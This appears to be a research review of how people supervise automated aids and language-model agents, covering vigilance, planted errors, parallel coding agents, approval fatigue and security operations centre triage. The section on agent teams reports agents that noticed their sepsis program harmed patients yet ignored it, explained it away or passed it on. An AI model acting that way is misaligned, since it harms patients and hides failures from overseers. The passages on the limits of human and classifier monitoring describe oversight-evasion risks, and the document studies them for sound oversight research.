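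False alarms mainly reduce compliance, so people respond to alerts late or not at all. Misses mainly reduce reliance, so people go back to watching the raw data and their other tasks suffer. In a later experiment, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and did more harm overall than misses. As the earlier base-rate example showed, even an accurate aid will raise many false alarms when the events it looks for are rare.

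It is sensible to rely less on an aid that misses errors, but people can do this only if they find out about the misses. Drone operators can find out from the gauges. Errors in an agent's text are much harder to see, so an analyst will know a good deal about the aid's false alarms and almost nothing about its misses. The analyst may therefore come to trust an aid that raises few alarms, even if it deserves less trust than one that raises many.

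### Giving the task back and planting errors

One remedy for complacency is to give the automated task back to the person from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* lists this among the well-established findings, and its computer model of an operator reproduces it. The missile analyst could do every twentieth shipping search by hand. This takes time but reminds the analyst what the raw records look like. It is unknown whether one search in twenty is enough, since the research covers operators who took over a control task, not people who read documents.

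Another remedy is to plant known errors so that the person sees errors more often. Many countries already require this in airport screening, where software inserts a fake gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag and tells the screener afterwards. The practice is used mainly to train and monitor screeners.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained one. Adding 50 displays with planted targets, followed by feedback, increased the share of real targets students found, and false alarms stayed at about 2% or less. In a later experiment with eye tracking, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. People looked sooner at items that resembled the planted targets but did not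 inspect more items.

Planting errors may help people find only errors of the same kind. When people searched for both Ts and Os and the researchers planted only one of the two letters, detection of the other did not improve. Planted wrong dates would probably help an analyst find wrong dates but not omitted reports. Whoever plants the errors therefore has to know in advance what kinds of mistake the agents make, and the rare kinds are the hardest to anticipate. They also have to remove every planted error before it reaches a reader or another agent.

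Earlier researchers tried to reduce misses by inserting targets in bursts. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe an experiment by Wolfe's group in which people checked 1,000 bags at 2% prevalence, interrupted by ten blocks of 40 bags in which half contained a target. The miss rate in the ordinary bags fell to that in the blocks, but false alarms rose. The effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that using bursts was the only one of seven remedies that worked for Wolfe's group. The failed remedies included forcing people to slow down and having two people search together.

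Deceiving people can also make them more suspicious. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports success with false feedback, and in earlier experiments of this kind researchers told people they had missed targets that were never there. This seems a bad idea in an intelligence agency, because analysts who discovered the deception would have reason to doubt genuine corrections too.

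### Second checkers, samples and judging first

A second checker helps less than one might expect, because the two people tend to miss the same things. However, the findings are mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which double reading reduced the low-prevalence effect.

Chen and Howe compared double reading with planted targets at about the same total workload. In one arrangement, two people read every image and a reviewer settled disagreements, as in the Australian breast screening programme the researchers hoped to improve. In the other, one person read each image, and the readers used the time saved to read images with planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The readers knew that some targets were planted.

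Readers in the second arrangement took an average of 22.8 seconds to call an image clear, compared with 13.5 seconds in the first. They probably found more targets and raised more false alarms, and it was not clear that they had become any better at telling targets from false alarms. The result was similar with blurred discs that looked more like tumours. Chen and Howe had hoped to go on to a clinical trial but decided not to recommend one. With only seven pairs of readers in each experiment, they could have missed a real advantage.

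In simple searches, some errors occur because people get so used to pressing "absent" that they press it before thinking. They can often correct these errors if the software lets them, but being able to change a response does not help in difficult searches. An "undo" button might therefore help an analyst who has approved forty outputs in a row by habit, but not one who has misread a source.

Becker and colleagues also describe a change of instructions that removed the effect completely. Instead of saying whether a target was present, people pointed to the item that most resembled one. But every image then produces a suspect, and the effect returned when other researchers asked people to decide whether the suspect was a real target. Analysts may be better placed than baggage screeners, because they could pick the three most doubtful of twenty outputs and check them against the sources instead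 of rereading the same text. Nobody seems to have tried this with analysts.

An agency could also make the analyst commit to a judgement, such as who owns the ship, before showing the agent's answer. This directly guards against following bad advice, because the analyst makes the judgement before seeing any. But it returns most of the work to the analyst, so it makes sense only for a few important outputs. It also doesn't help if the analyst and the agent trust the same bad source.

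Finally, reviewing a random sample is a good way to measure how often agents are wrong, but it does poorly at catching individual errors. Its value depends on how long a thorough check takes.

### An overseer with 200 outputs a day

Suppose an analyst oversees agents that produce 200 outputs a day, of which 1%, or two, are wrong. Skimming an output takes one minute and checking it thoroughly takes ten. Suppose also that a thorough check catches every error, while skimming misses 30% of errors when 1% of outputs are wrong and 16% when 10% are wrong. The miss rates for skimming are a rough guide taken from the baggage experiment by Wolfe and colleagues.

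Someone has to plant 20 errors to raise the share of wrong outputs to 10% (22 out of 220). The calculation for two checkers assumes they miss errors independently, so 9% of errors (30% × 30%) get past both.

| Arrangement | Minutes a day | Real errors caught | Real errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person skims all 200 | 200 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| One person skims all 200 and 20 planted errors | 220 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
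| Two people each skim all 200 | 400 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| One person checks a random 20 thoroughly | 200 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

By this calculation, planting errors halves the misses for only 20 extra minutes of work. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes that planted errors resemble real ones and ignores the time spent on extra false alarms. The estimate for the second checker is also optimistic. If the second person found only a third of the errors the first had missed, 0.4 errors a day would still get through, and each additional error caught would take about 17 hours of skimming.

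The random sample catches one error every five days, but after 50 days the analyst has checked 1,000 outputs thoroughly. If 10 of them were wrong, the agents' true error rate is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%. Skimming cannot provide such an estimate because the analyst does not know how many errors they missed. Planted errors help estimate how many were missed. If the analyst finds 84% of them, they probably miss about 16% of real errors, at least those of the same kind. Evans and colleagues suggest using inserted mammograms in a similar way to audit radiologists.

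The miss rates borrowed from the image experiments are probably too low for text. People in those experiments knew what they were looking for, and it was somewhere on the screen. An analyst who skims a summary may not know what form the mistake will take, and if the mistake is an omission, there is nothing in the text to find.

Suppose the agents then improve until only 0.1% of their outputs are wrong, or one every five days. Even if the analyst now misses half of these errors, only 0.1 a day get through, compared with 0.6 before. Better agents therefore still lead to better reports, although the analyst catches a smaller share of the errors. But each error caught now takes 33 hours of skimming, up from about two hours and twenty minutes.

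At that point, a manager could reasonably stop the routine skimming and use the 200 minutes a day to check thoroughly the 20 outputs most likely to influence a serious decision. It would be worse to keep the skimming and trust the agents with more dangerous work on the grounds that a person looks at everything.

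## Studies of people supervising several language-model agents

Software developers supply the first direct evidence about supervising several agents that write, because many of them already do it. Earlier experiments studied drone operators and baggage screeners, who did not supervise such agents. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions that customers' agents took through the company's public interface, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, cite surveys in which the share of developers using agents rose from 31% in 2025 to 59% in April 2026, though the later survey was smaller.

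Directing language-model agents resembles supervisory control of older automated systems, but the stages differ. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers direct coding agents on their own projects and asked them to draw how they did it. An older account of supervisory control, based on autopilots and industrial robots, has five stages: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. From the developers' drawings, the researchers derived seven: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, fix by hand, and save instructions for reuse. The older account had no separate stages for waiting or for reviewing finished work.

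### Three sessions at a time

Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 researchers and developers at Microsoft who regularly ran several coding agents in parallel. Eight of them usually had three sessions open. Each participant's maximum ranged from three to eight sessions at once, except for one person who sent small, isolated jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. Participants mostly started extra sessions to avoid waiting for the first one. Long, Shi and colleagues chose them for their experience, so three sessions is the usual number for keen early users and may be more than most people would choose.

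All 14 participants said that coordinating and monitoring the agents took real effort. They found agents that had stopped some time earlier to ask a question, and they missed questions and errors more often than other signals. One participant had forgotten what they told the agent in the first window by the time they returned to it. Another let agents work on overlapping parts of a project, then spent longer reconciling the results than doing the tasks one after the other would have taken.

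Much of this is the same problem as in the MAUVE simulator, where aircraft waited mostly because the operator had not noticed that they needed help. The developers had invented their own remedies. They planned which tasks could run side by side, kept the agents' files separate, wrote logs, arranged their windows so they could see every session at once, and tried to work out which agent would need them next.

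### The ParallelPilot experiment

Long and colleagues built these habits into a program called ParallelPilot, which runs alongside a developer's usual tools. A planning screen shows which tasks depend on each other or would change the same file. A log keeps each session's history, with short summaries. A dashboard shows which agents are running, which have finished and which are waiting for an answer.

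Sixteen developers from the same company tried it. All had run agents in parallel before, but 15 of them rated themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced. Each worked on two small software projects, one with ParallelPilot and one with an ordinary coding assistant, in an order that varied between participants. Each project had six tickets (short descriptions of a change to make) and a limit of 20 minutes. The researchers took these results from logs and recordings:

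| Measured | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Participants who completed all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |

Throughput therefore rose by 63%, and people used about one more agent at their busiest moment. Participants also rated their experience on a scale from 1 to 7:

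| Self-reported | Without | With | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed when an agent finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 | Yes |
| Had a clear picture of overall progress | 3.44 | 6.06 | Yes |
| Tracking the agents took mental effort | 4.63 | 2.75 | Yes |
| Switching between sessions disrupted focus | 4.50 | 2.69 | Yes |
| Felt in control | 3.94 | 4.31 | No |
| Succeeded in redirecting an agent | 3.94 | 4.13 | No |
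| Felt confident delegating without watching | 4.06 | 4.63 | No |

In terms of the fan-out formula, the program seems to have cut wait time, because people noticed sooner that an agent needed them. It helped much less with the interaction that followed. A dashboard can show that an agent has stopped, but the developer still has to read the code to judge whether the agent took a sensible approach. When the researchers asked which set-up made the agents' output easier to verify, nine participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose the ordinary tools.

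Some participants saw a downside to the program. Without it, they had to work out what each agent was doing every time they came back to it, which was tedious but refreshed their memory. With the summaries, one participant described "giving up my internal representation", another admitted to thinking less hard, and a third noticed a tendency to keep moving forward instead of asking the agents follow-up questions. These are remarks from a few people after a short session, but they describe the loss of situation awareness that the National Academies committee feared for analysts who read summaries instead of reports.

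The 63% calls for caution because Long and colleagues did not measure how accurately people verified the code. They did check that each completed ticket matched a real code change, but nobody had to review the code systematically or merge it into a shared version. For an analyst, the nearest equivalent would be the number of draft paragraphs agents produce before anyone opens the sources. The sessions were also too short for people to forget much between visits to an agent.

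The experiment also doesn't show how many agents a person can supervise. Two of the six tickets changed the same file and another two had to be done in order, so only about four could sensibly run at once. People who finished all six early had nothing left to do. The researchers tested the program only as a whole, and its users had also watched a five-minute introduction to the method, so some of the gain may have come from the introduction. Of the eight people who used ParallelPilot first, six said they applied what they had learned when working without it, which probably reduced the measured difference.

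### What people do while an agent works

In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied what people do while an agent works, besides starting another one. They first interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents every day. Ten often watched the agent work, to catch wrong assumptions, but found its log hard to follow and felt they were wasting time. Eleven switched to another work task, and seven picked up their phone or looked at social media. Nobody could plan the time well, because an agent might finish in seconds or take an hour.

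The researchers then built Sidecar, a second chat window beside the main one. It can read everything the agent does but cannot change the agent's work. It lists decisions the agent made without being told to, such as a formula for the number of dishes at a shared meal, and suggests ideas to consider next. Users can ask it questions and draft their next instruction while they wait.

Sixteen people did two tasks of about 15 minutes each, one with Sidecar and one without. Half made short videos and half built small web applications. The software recorded 119 waits, with a median length of about 75 seconds. People spent 35% of the waiting time in other browser tabs without Sidecar and 13% with it. They left the agent's tab in 26 of 56 waits without Sidecar and in 7 of 63 with it.

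The other results are median ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. With Sidecar, people felt their attention was less fragmented (3 instead of 6) and that they made more progress during the wait (5 instead of 2), but they found the work more mentally demanding (5 instead of 2.5). Some of that effort was useful thinking about the task, but some went into interpreting suggestions and relating them to what the agent was doing, especially when the suggestions came quickly or concerned work several steps ahead. An analyst who fills every pause this way may stay better informed but be more tired later in the day.

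Pu and colleagues also conclude that someone who turns to another task, such as email, while an agent works has to monitor both instead of making one clean switch. In the usual laboratory experiment, the interrupted task stays as it was until the person returns, whereas an agent carries on and may finish, stall or ask a question at any moment. Six participants described breaking off a side task to check whether the agent needed them.

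The researchers inferred this from logs and interviews. They did not measure how much worse people did at the side task or how long they took to resume the main one. The idea is plausible, and it suggests that laboratory studies could underestimate how much switching hurts the performance of people who work with agents, because part of the loss occurs before they switch back. A reliable alert when the agent stops should reduce the need to keep checking. That may be why ParallelPilot's users found switching less disruptive even though they had more agents running.

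Staying with one agent is also not always better. Participants spent some of their time in other tabs shopping, but one used it to answer a manager's questions. An analyst with unread reports cannot study one properly in 75 seconds but has plenty of time to do so during a 20-minute search. The participants were also new to Sidecar, and five cited its novelty as a reason for their interest.

### Agents that speak up unasked

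Sidecar's suggestions stay in a corner until someone looks at them, but an assistant that raises a matter itself needs a good moment to do so. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested such an assistant in a code editor made by JetBrains. For five days, 15 professional developers used it in their real work. It offered unrequested advice on code quality when a developer gave the AI an ambiguous instruction, rejected an edit the AI had proposed, or committed code, which means saving a finished piece of work to the project's history.

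The assistant made 229 such offers. Developers took up 52% of those that followed a commit, but dismissed 62% of those made mid-task, for instance after a rejected edit. This agrees with the laboratory findings, since a commit is a natural breakpoint. But the offers also differed in content. After a commit, the assistant proposed a review of the finished work, whereas after a rejected edit it offered more advice to someone who had just turned its advice down. Developers might have dismissed the second kind of offer whenever it came.

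Developers also took an average of 45 seconds to interpret a well-timed unrequested suggestion, compared with 101 seconds for one they had asked for. Kuo and colleagues think the well-timed suggestions fitted better with what people already had in mind. The difference could also arise because people ask for help with their harder problems and so get answers that take longer to understand. Either way, the 45-second average suggests that people may spend far longer on an agent's message than the few seconds they needed in the laboratory studies to find their place again afterwards.

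The same question of timing arises when the person interrupts the agent. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examines 1,403 errors by agents that browsed the web and edited documents and spreadsheets. The agents recovered from 725 of them (52%) without help. A supervisor who stepped in at every error would intervene unnecessarily about half the time, while one who always waited would leave 678 errors uncorrected. In 172 of the recoveries, the agent gave no visible sign that it had recognised the mistake, so a supervisor would have had no such sign to help decide whether to wait. The agents ran on models from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may recover more often.

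### Approving, interrupting and tiring

In data on ordinary use of Claude Code that Anthropic published in February 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving every step to watching for trouble. That may be right, but the figures would look much the same if people had only moved their corrections from before an action to after it. The figures also compare different people, and those who found the agent unreliable may have given up long before their 750th session. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many errors users missed.

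The agent also stops on its own, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. According to another Claude model's classification, it stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to ask about a vague request in 13%, and to ask for approval in 11%. So in at least half of the stops, the agent asked the person for a judgement, the kind of message that took up most of the time in the earlier example of an analyst with ten agents.

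In August 2026 Anthropic stopped asking most individual and team users of Claude Code for approval by default, and had an automated classifier check each action instead. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) gives as evidence for the change that users had approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. That rate alone does not prove that users were careless, since a careful person would also approve nearly every request if nearly all of them were safe.

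In the experiment behind the decision, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

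The two checks together would have done hardly better than the classifier alone. The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those, about 5%. A person who approves actions after such a filter therefore adds little, at least when they review dozens of similar-looking requests.

Anthropic published these figures to support a change to its own product. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may do better when their own files are at risk. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, and a classifier that blocked many harmless ones would also cause interruptions. But the fall from 17% to 5%, which happened within a single session, is what one would expect from research on complacency and rare targets.

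Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presented for approval. Plans may be wrong more often than single commands, or depend more on taste. Still, an analyst is likely to give more thought to a proposed line of research seen once than to the fortieth request to open a database.

Surveys also describe how people experience this work, although they cannot show how well people do it. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents gave such approvals more often than others. Knowing the risk evidently did not make them more careful, though heavy users may both hear of more incidents and face more approval requests.

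Most of the developers said that agents had reduced their workload, and many said that supervising agents was mentally demanding. Both can be true, because an agent takes over routine typing and leaves the person with a shorter day, more of which is spent making decisions. Measuring only the hours saved would miss this mental demand. Before the ParallelPilot experiment, 14 of its 16 participants also said that switching between sessions was mentally taxing, and 11 said they missed changes in an agent's status.

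The survey was open only to adults who currently used coding agents. Most of the 583 submissions came through social media posts and referrals, and Wu and colleagues discarded almost two thirds of the total for reasons such as duplication, bots and hurried answers. They did not aim for a representative sample, and they wrote their own questions instead of using an established measure of fatigue. The survey is good evidence that supervision can be tiring even when the workload is lighter, but it does not reliably show how common this is.

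### Agents that leave a problem to one another

A person can avoid some of this work by letting agents supervise each other, but Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) show in *Aligning AI Teams* why that may fail. They asked either one agent or a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

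The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even treating only the 27 needed to reach 95% brought the average to $1,445.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other recent models and 5 points or less with two weaker ones. In a second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. A test of one agent is therefore a poor guide to how a team of the same agents will behave.

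The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. They had another model read the records of each run and note whether any agent had tested the complete program, whether any had discovered that it harmed patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. All three happened less often in teams. Agents kept to their own part of the program, and those that noticed harm were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or pass the problem on. Across all the models, a single agent's program scored 24 points higher on safety than a team's. The difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers took the three behaviours into account.

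The model that read the records had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation. The explanation was also weaker for the news job, where the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one of the five models.

Teams did not consistently improve when agents shared a group chat or reviewed each other's work, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Naming one programmer as safety lead, responsible for the whole program and free to change any part of it, helped more. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written statement of the safety requirements from the manager. The lead got the complete program tested and repaired, while the statement seems to have made each agent's decisions more cautious without leading to more tests.

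All the agents were versions of Claude, and no person supervised them, but the missile analyst's agents could easily fall into the same pattern. One finds a report, another translates it and a third drafts a paragraph. Each does its own part acceptably, but none compares the paragraph with the original report, and the analyst might assume that they had. An agent responsible for the whole paragraph could make that comparison, but it might miss the same errors as the others if it runs on the same model, and the analyst might check less because it is there.

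### From code to intelligence judgements

Developers can run the code their agents write, and a test often shows within minutes whether it does what it should. Version control software keeps the agents' changes apart, warns when two of them have altered the same lines, and can restore yesterday's version. Analysts have no equivalent way to test their agents' judgements. If one agent writes that a new building houses a production line and another writes that it is a repair hall, no warning appears, and the judgement may stay untested for a year.

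This difference affects how many agents a person can supervise. Suppose an agent works for 10 minutes before it needs attention. A developer who can check the result with a one-minute test has a fan-out of 10/1 + 1 = 11, while an analyst who needs 10 minutes with the sources has a fan-out of 10/10 + 1 = 2. Even with tests available, the developers in these studies settled on about three agents, partly because tests cover only some possible errors and reviewing unfamiliar code is slow. Three agents may therefore be too many for an analyst whose checks take longer.

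Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, argue on theoretical grounds, without data, that people cannot always fully verify an agent's output even afterwards, and that fluent text can hide weak evidence. They warn that a person and an agent may share an accurate picture of the work while the person loses real oversight of it. The ParallelPilot ratings fit part of this account, since people's awareness of their agents improved a great deal but their sense of control barely changed. An analyst with a good dashboard could likewise be well informed about the agents' work without really overseeing it, and might not find out because there would be no failing test to reveal the problem.

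The findings about attention should carry over best to intelligence analysis, because they depend little on what the agents produce. Analysts will probably miss questions from agents in other windows, keep checking on agents while doing other work, and approve later requests with less care than early ones. The throughput gain is least likely to carry over, because it depends on work that nobody had to verify.

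Software or a colleague can quickly check some of an analyst's work, such as whether a cited report exists, whether a quotation appears in it, and whether a ship's registration number matches its name. These checks work somewhat like tests, so the developers' experience is a reasonable guide for agents on such tasks. But no quick check can settle whether the building is a decoy, and an analyst who puts three agents on that question will get no early sign if three is too many.

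## Field studies of offices, security operations centres and intelligence analysts

The coding experiments lasted about 20 minutes per project, and the researchers chose the tasks. In field studies, researchers watch people do their own jobs for days or months. The researchers can't control what happens, so they can seldom be sure what caused what, but they see things a short session leaves out, such as the tasks people drop and never resume.

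### How office workers divide their day

In *No Task Left Behind?*, Mark, Gonzalez and Harris (2005) shadowed 24 people at a company that provided computing and accounting services to bond managers. Seven were managers, eight software developers and nine financial analysts, several of whom monitored trades on a terminal. A researcher spent half a day learning each person's work, then followed that person for three days and timed their phone calls, emails and conversations to the second.

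The researchers grouped these events by purpose. If someone phoned a bank about a payment and then emailed a colleague about it, both events belonged to one task, which Mark and colleagues call a working sphere. They inferred the purpose from what people said while working, questions at the end of each day and later interviews, but could not assign about 11% of the day to a task. They recorded an interruption if someone left a task with a sentence half typed, but counted that stretch of work as finished if the person sent the email before moving on.

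On average, people spent 11 minutes on a task before moving to another. Interruptions ended 57% of these stretches. The data cover 2,246 stretches, or about 31 per person per day, of which about 18 ended in an interruption.

About half of the interruptions (52%) were internal, meaning that people interrupted themselves. Managers had more external interruptions than internal ones, while analysts and developers had about equal numbers of each. People mostly interrupted themselves to deal with personal matters, to organise their work, or for reasons the researchers could not identify. Mark and colleagues suggest that some of these breaks let a hard problem incubate, which an observer timing the work cannot distinguish from distraction. One analyst described still thinking about a problem "in the background".

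The office workers therefore had only eight or nine outside interruptions a day, while the analyst with ten agents in the earlier example received 160 messages a day. The figures are not directly comparable, because Mark and colleagues counted only interruptions that took someone to a different task. But even if nine in ten of the agents' messages concerned the analyst's current task, the other 16 would be nearly twice as many outside interruptions as the office workers had.

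The office workers described interruptions that forced them onto another task as far more disruptive than those that did not. One manager called questions about his current task "interactions" because they helped him think. In the laboratory experiment with emails, however, relevant questions caused as much stress as irrelevant ones, possibly because the participants only had to supply answers, while the manager got something useful from his colleagues. If so, a relevant finding from an agent might help an analyst, but a relevant request would still be a burden.

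Interrupted stretches of work lasted longer than uninterrupted ones, at 12 minutes 40 seconds against 8 minutes 58 seconds. Mark and colleagues find it ironic that people seemed more likely to be pulled away from a task the more involved they had become. But random interruptions would produce the same pattern, because a longer stretch leaves more time for one to occur.

### Eleven minutes, three minutes and forty seconds

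How fragmented work looks depends on the unit of activity measured. *Neurotics Can't Focus* (Mark, Iqbal and colleagues, 2016) tracked the online activity of forty office workers for two weeks and found that their median focus on the screen lasted 40 seconds. In an earlier study cited in that paper, people switched between events, such as calls or documents, about every three minutes.

The 11-minute figure refers to a whole task and the 40-second figure to a spell of activity on a computer, so the difference between them does not show a fall in attention. The missile analyst might spend half an hour comparing a satellite image with two reports, changing windows every 40 seconds without leaving the task. Software that looks for a good moment to interrupt could easily misclassify this as idle browsing.

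In the 2016 study, people who scored higher on neuroticism, the tendency to experience negative emotions, had shorter spells of focus. A single notification setting for a whole office will therefore suit some people badly, but the correlation isn't enough to work out which setting would suit them better.

People cause so many of their own interruptions that holding back messages can solve only part of the problem. In *Effects of Individual Differences in Blocking Workplace Distractions* (Mark, Czerwinski and Iqbal, 2018), 32 office workers used software that blocked online distractions for a week. They rated their focus and productivity significantly higher, and those who felt least in control of their work benefited most. Participants rated themselves and knew the software was on, so expectation may explain some of the gain. An agency also can't block AI agents the way it would block a shopping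 site, because some of their messages would be questions that need an answer.

### Coming back to a task

People resumed 77% of interrupted work the same day, not counting work interrupted in the last hour of the day. On average, they returned to it after 25 minutes and worked on more than two other tasks in between.

People spent most of the 25 minutes working on something else, so the figure is not the resumption lag of the laboratory studies and doesn't show that people need that long to regain their concentration. Estimates of 10 to 25 minutes for recovering from an interruption may partly confuse time away from a task with resumption lag. The times also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 55 minutes, and a few very long absences probably raised the average a good deal.

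Workers said that doing other tasks before returning to the original one caused most of the disruption. By the time they came back, other windows often covered the document, hiding the blinking cursor that would have reminded them where they were. One worker said he sometimes forgot what he had been testing and tested the same thing again, much as students in the UNRAVEL experiment repeated steps.

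People returned the same day to 82% of the interrupted tasks for which they were accountable, but to only 44% of those where they were helping someone else. If one analyst's agent asks a second analyst to comment on a hypothesis, the second analyst is helping someone else, so an interruption could easily leave the request unanswered.

In about 10% of cases, a call or visit from a colleague prompted people to resume a task. These tasks had waited 62 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for tasks that people resumed unprompted, probably because the reminders reached people who had forgotten the task rather than because reminders cause delay. These people had also spent less time on the task before the interruption (9 minutes instead of 13), and Mark and colleagues suggest that automatic reminders would be most useful after such short periods of work.

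Fifteen of the 24 people sat next to a teammate in an open office, and the other nine sat apart from theirs. Those beside a teammate had more of their work interrupted (63% versus 49%) but worked for longer at a stretch (12 minutes versus 10). Neighbours could hear when a phone call ended and wait until then to ask something. An agent cannot detect such breakpoints unless somebody gives it comparable information. The researchers did not decide who sat where, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

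González and Mark (2005) observed 36 office workers in two companies and found that they coped by constantly renewing their overview of their tasks and planning how to move between them. The developers who ran several coding agents had much the same habits. Workers at the bond company, who had no agents to supervise, spent 8% of the day, or about 38 minutes in eight hours, organising their work.

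### Analysts who triage alerts all day

Security operations centres, where analysts protect an organisation's computers and networks, are the closest civilian workplace to an intelligence watch floor. Automated systems raise alerts about suspicious activity, and a first-line analyst gathers evidence from logs, decides whether the activity is harmless, and closes or escalates the alert. As in intelligence work, some of the people behind the activity try to make it look harmless.

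*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) cites research that found 90% of alerts are false and over 40% of centres are understaffed. Both figures are second-hand, and the first depends on what counts as false. For example, an alert may correctly report a login from abroad, even though the employee turns out to be on holiday. Still, the earlier base-rate example makes 90% plausible.

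Burnout has causes other than the volume of alerts. *Sonification in security operations centres* (2018) describes fieldwork by Sundaramurthy and colleagues, who placed students trained in anthropology in three centres as working analysts. The researchers modelled burnout as a cycle that links skills, empowerment, creativity and growth. In a hypothetical case, a manager who doubts a new analyst's skills might give them only routine alerts. The analyst would then learn little, and the manager would see no reason to trust them with more.

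An AI system that handles routine alerts could break this cycle if it frees analysts for harder investigations, but it could make things worse if their job becomes approving its decisions. A study that counted only alerts per person would not distinguish between these outcomes.

### Does AI triage save work or move it?

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, describes how 45 security analysts at one organisation used GPT-4 in live work. They sent it 3,090 queries over ten months. In 31% of these, the analysts wanted to understand a command, such as one an intruder might have typed, and in another 22% they asked for help with writing or editing. About 41% of the interactions were one-off, and only some of the analysts kept using the model.

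The total comes to about seven queries per analyst per month, or one every three working days. The analysts chose when to use the model, and used it mainly to look things up, so it is unlikely to have changed their workload much. GPT-4 is also an old model now, and working with an agent that investigates every alert without being asked would be very different.

The same survey lists larger effects from narrower tests. One tool with a language-model interface cut investigation time by 37% in a small evaluation, and another cut reporting time by 58% in case studies of past incidents. These results are useful for single tasks, but they do not show that analysts' overall workload fell, because the tests took place outside live operations and wrong answers had no consequences.

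A hypothetical case shows what a live study would need to measure. Suppose an analyst receives 100 alerts a day, ten of them real, and takes four minutes to investigate each alert. The miss rates are again those of the baggage experiment, which rose from 7% to 16% to 30% as real threats became rarer.

| Arrangement | Minutes a day | Real threats missed |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst investigates all 100 alerts | 400 | 1.6 |
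| AI closes 81 alerts, including one real one, and the analyst investigates the other 19 | 76 | 1.6 |
| The same, but the analyst also spends two minutes on each closed alert | 238 | 0.9 |
| AI closes 83 alerts, including three real ones, and the analyst investigates the other 17 | 68 | 3.5 |

With the better AI, the analyst saves four-fifths of the time and misses no more threats than before, because nearly half of the remaining alerts are real and people find targets more easily when they are common. Some of the work does move to checking if the analyst also reviews the closed alerts, but this is worthwhile here because it catches more threats and still leaves half of the time saving.

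The last row is worrying because the weaker AI more than doubles the number of missed threats, yet the analyst's day looks almost the same and is even slightly quieter. The only way to tell the two systems apart is to check closed alerts, which is dull work because nearly all of them are harmless. Thoroughly checking ten random closed alerts a day would probably reveal the difference within a few weeks. The calculation also treats the AI's errors as random, but a competent attacker would try to learn what the AI closes and imitate it. Intelligence analysts have the same problem with an adversary who builds decoys.

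Practitioners also worry about over-reliance on language models. It was the participants' central concern in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study of 25 people across the full range of roles in security operations centres. Earlier research that the study cites had found that these models can overlook critical details or give plausible but wrong recommendations. The interviews show that experienced people take the risk seriously, but they can't show how often it leads to a missed attack.

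### Local knowledge and short explanations

Two groups of researchers also built AI tools inside working centres. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes about fourteen months at a large university's security operations centre, which had 10 to 20 student analysts at a time, two full-time analysts and two managers. The researchers took part in the work, developed an AI companion based on what they saw and heard, and studied how analysts used it on live tickets.

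Triage there depended on written procedures and local knowledge of the university's systems, users and recurring alerts. An experienced analyst might know that one laboratory always moves huge files on a Sunday night. An AI system without this knowledge could write a persuasive account of data theft, which the analyst would have to spend time refuting. Similarly, an agent that drafts assessments of a missile programme might not know that a certain source always exaggerates dates.

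Students also learned the job at the centre, where they came to recognise harmless alerts by looking at a great many of them. If an AI system takes over these alerts, students will need another way to develop the judgement to supervise it.

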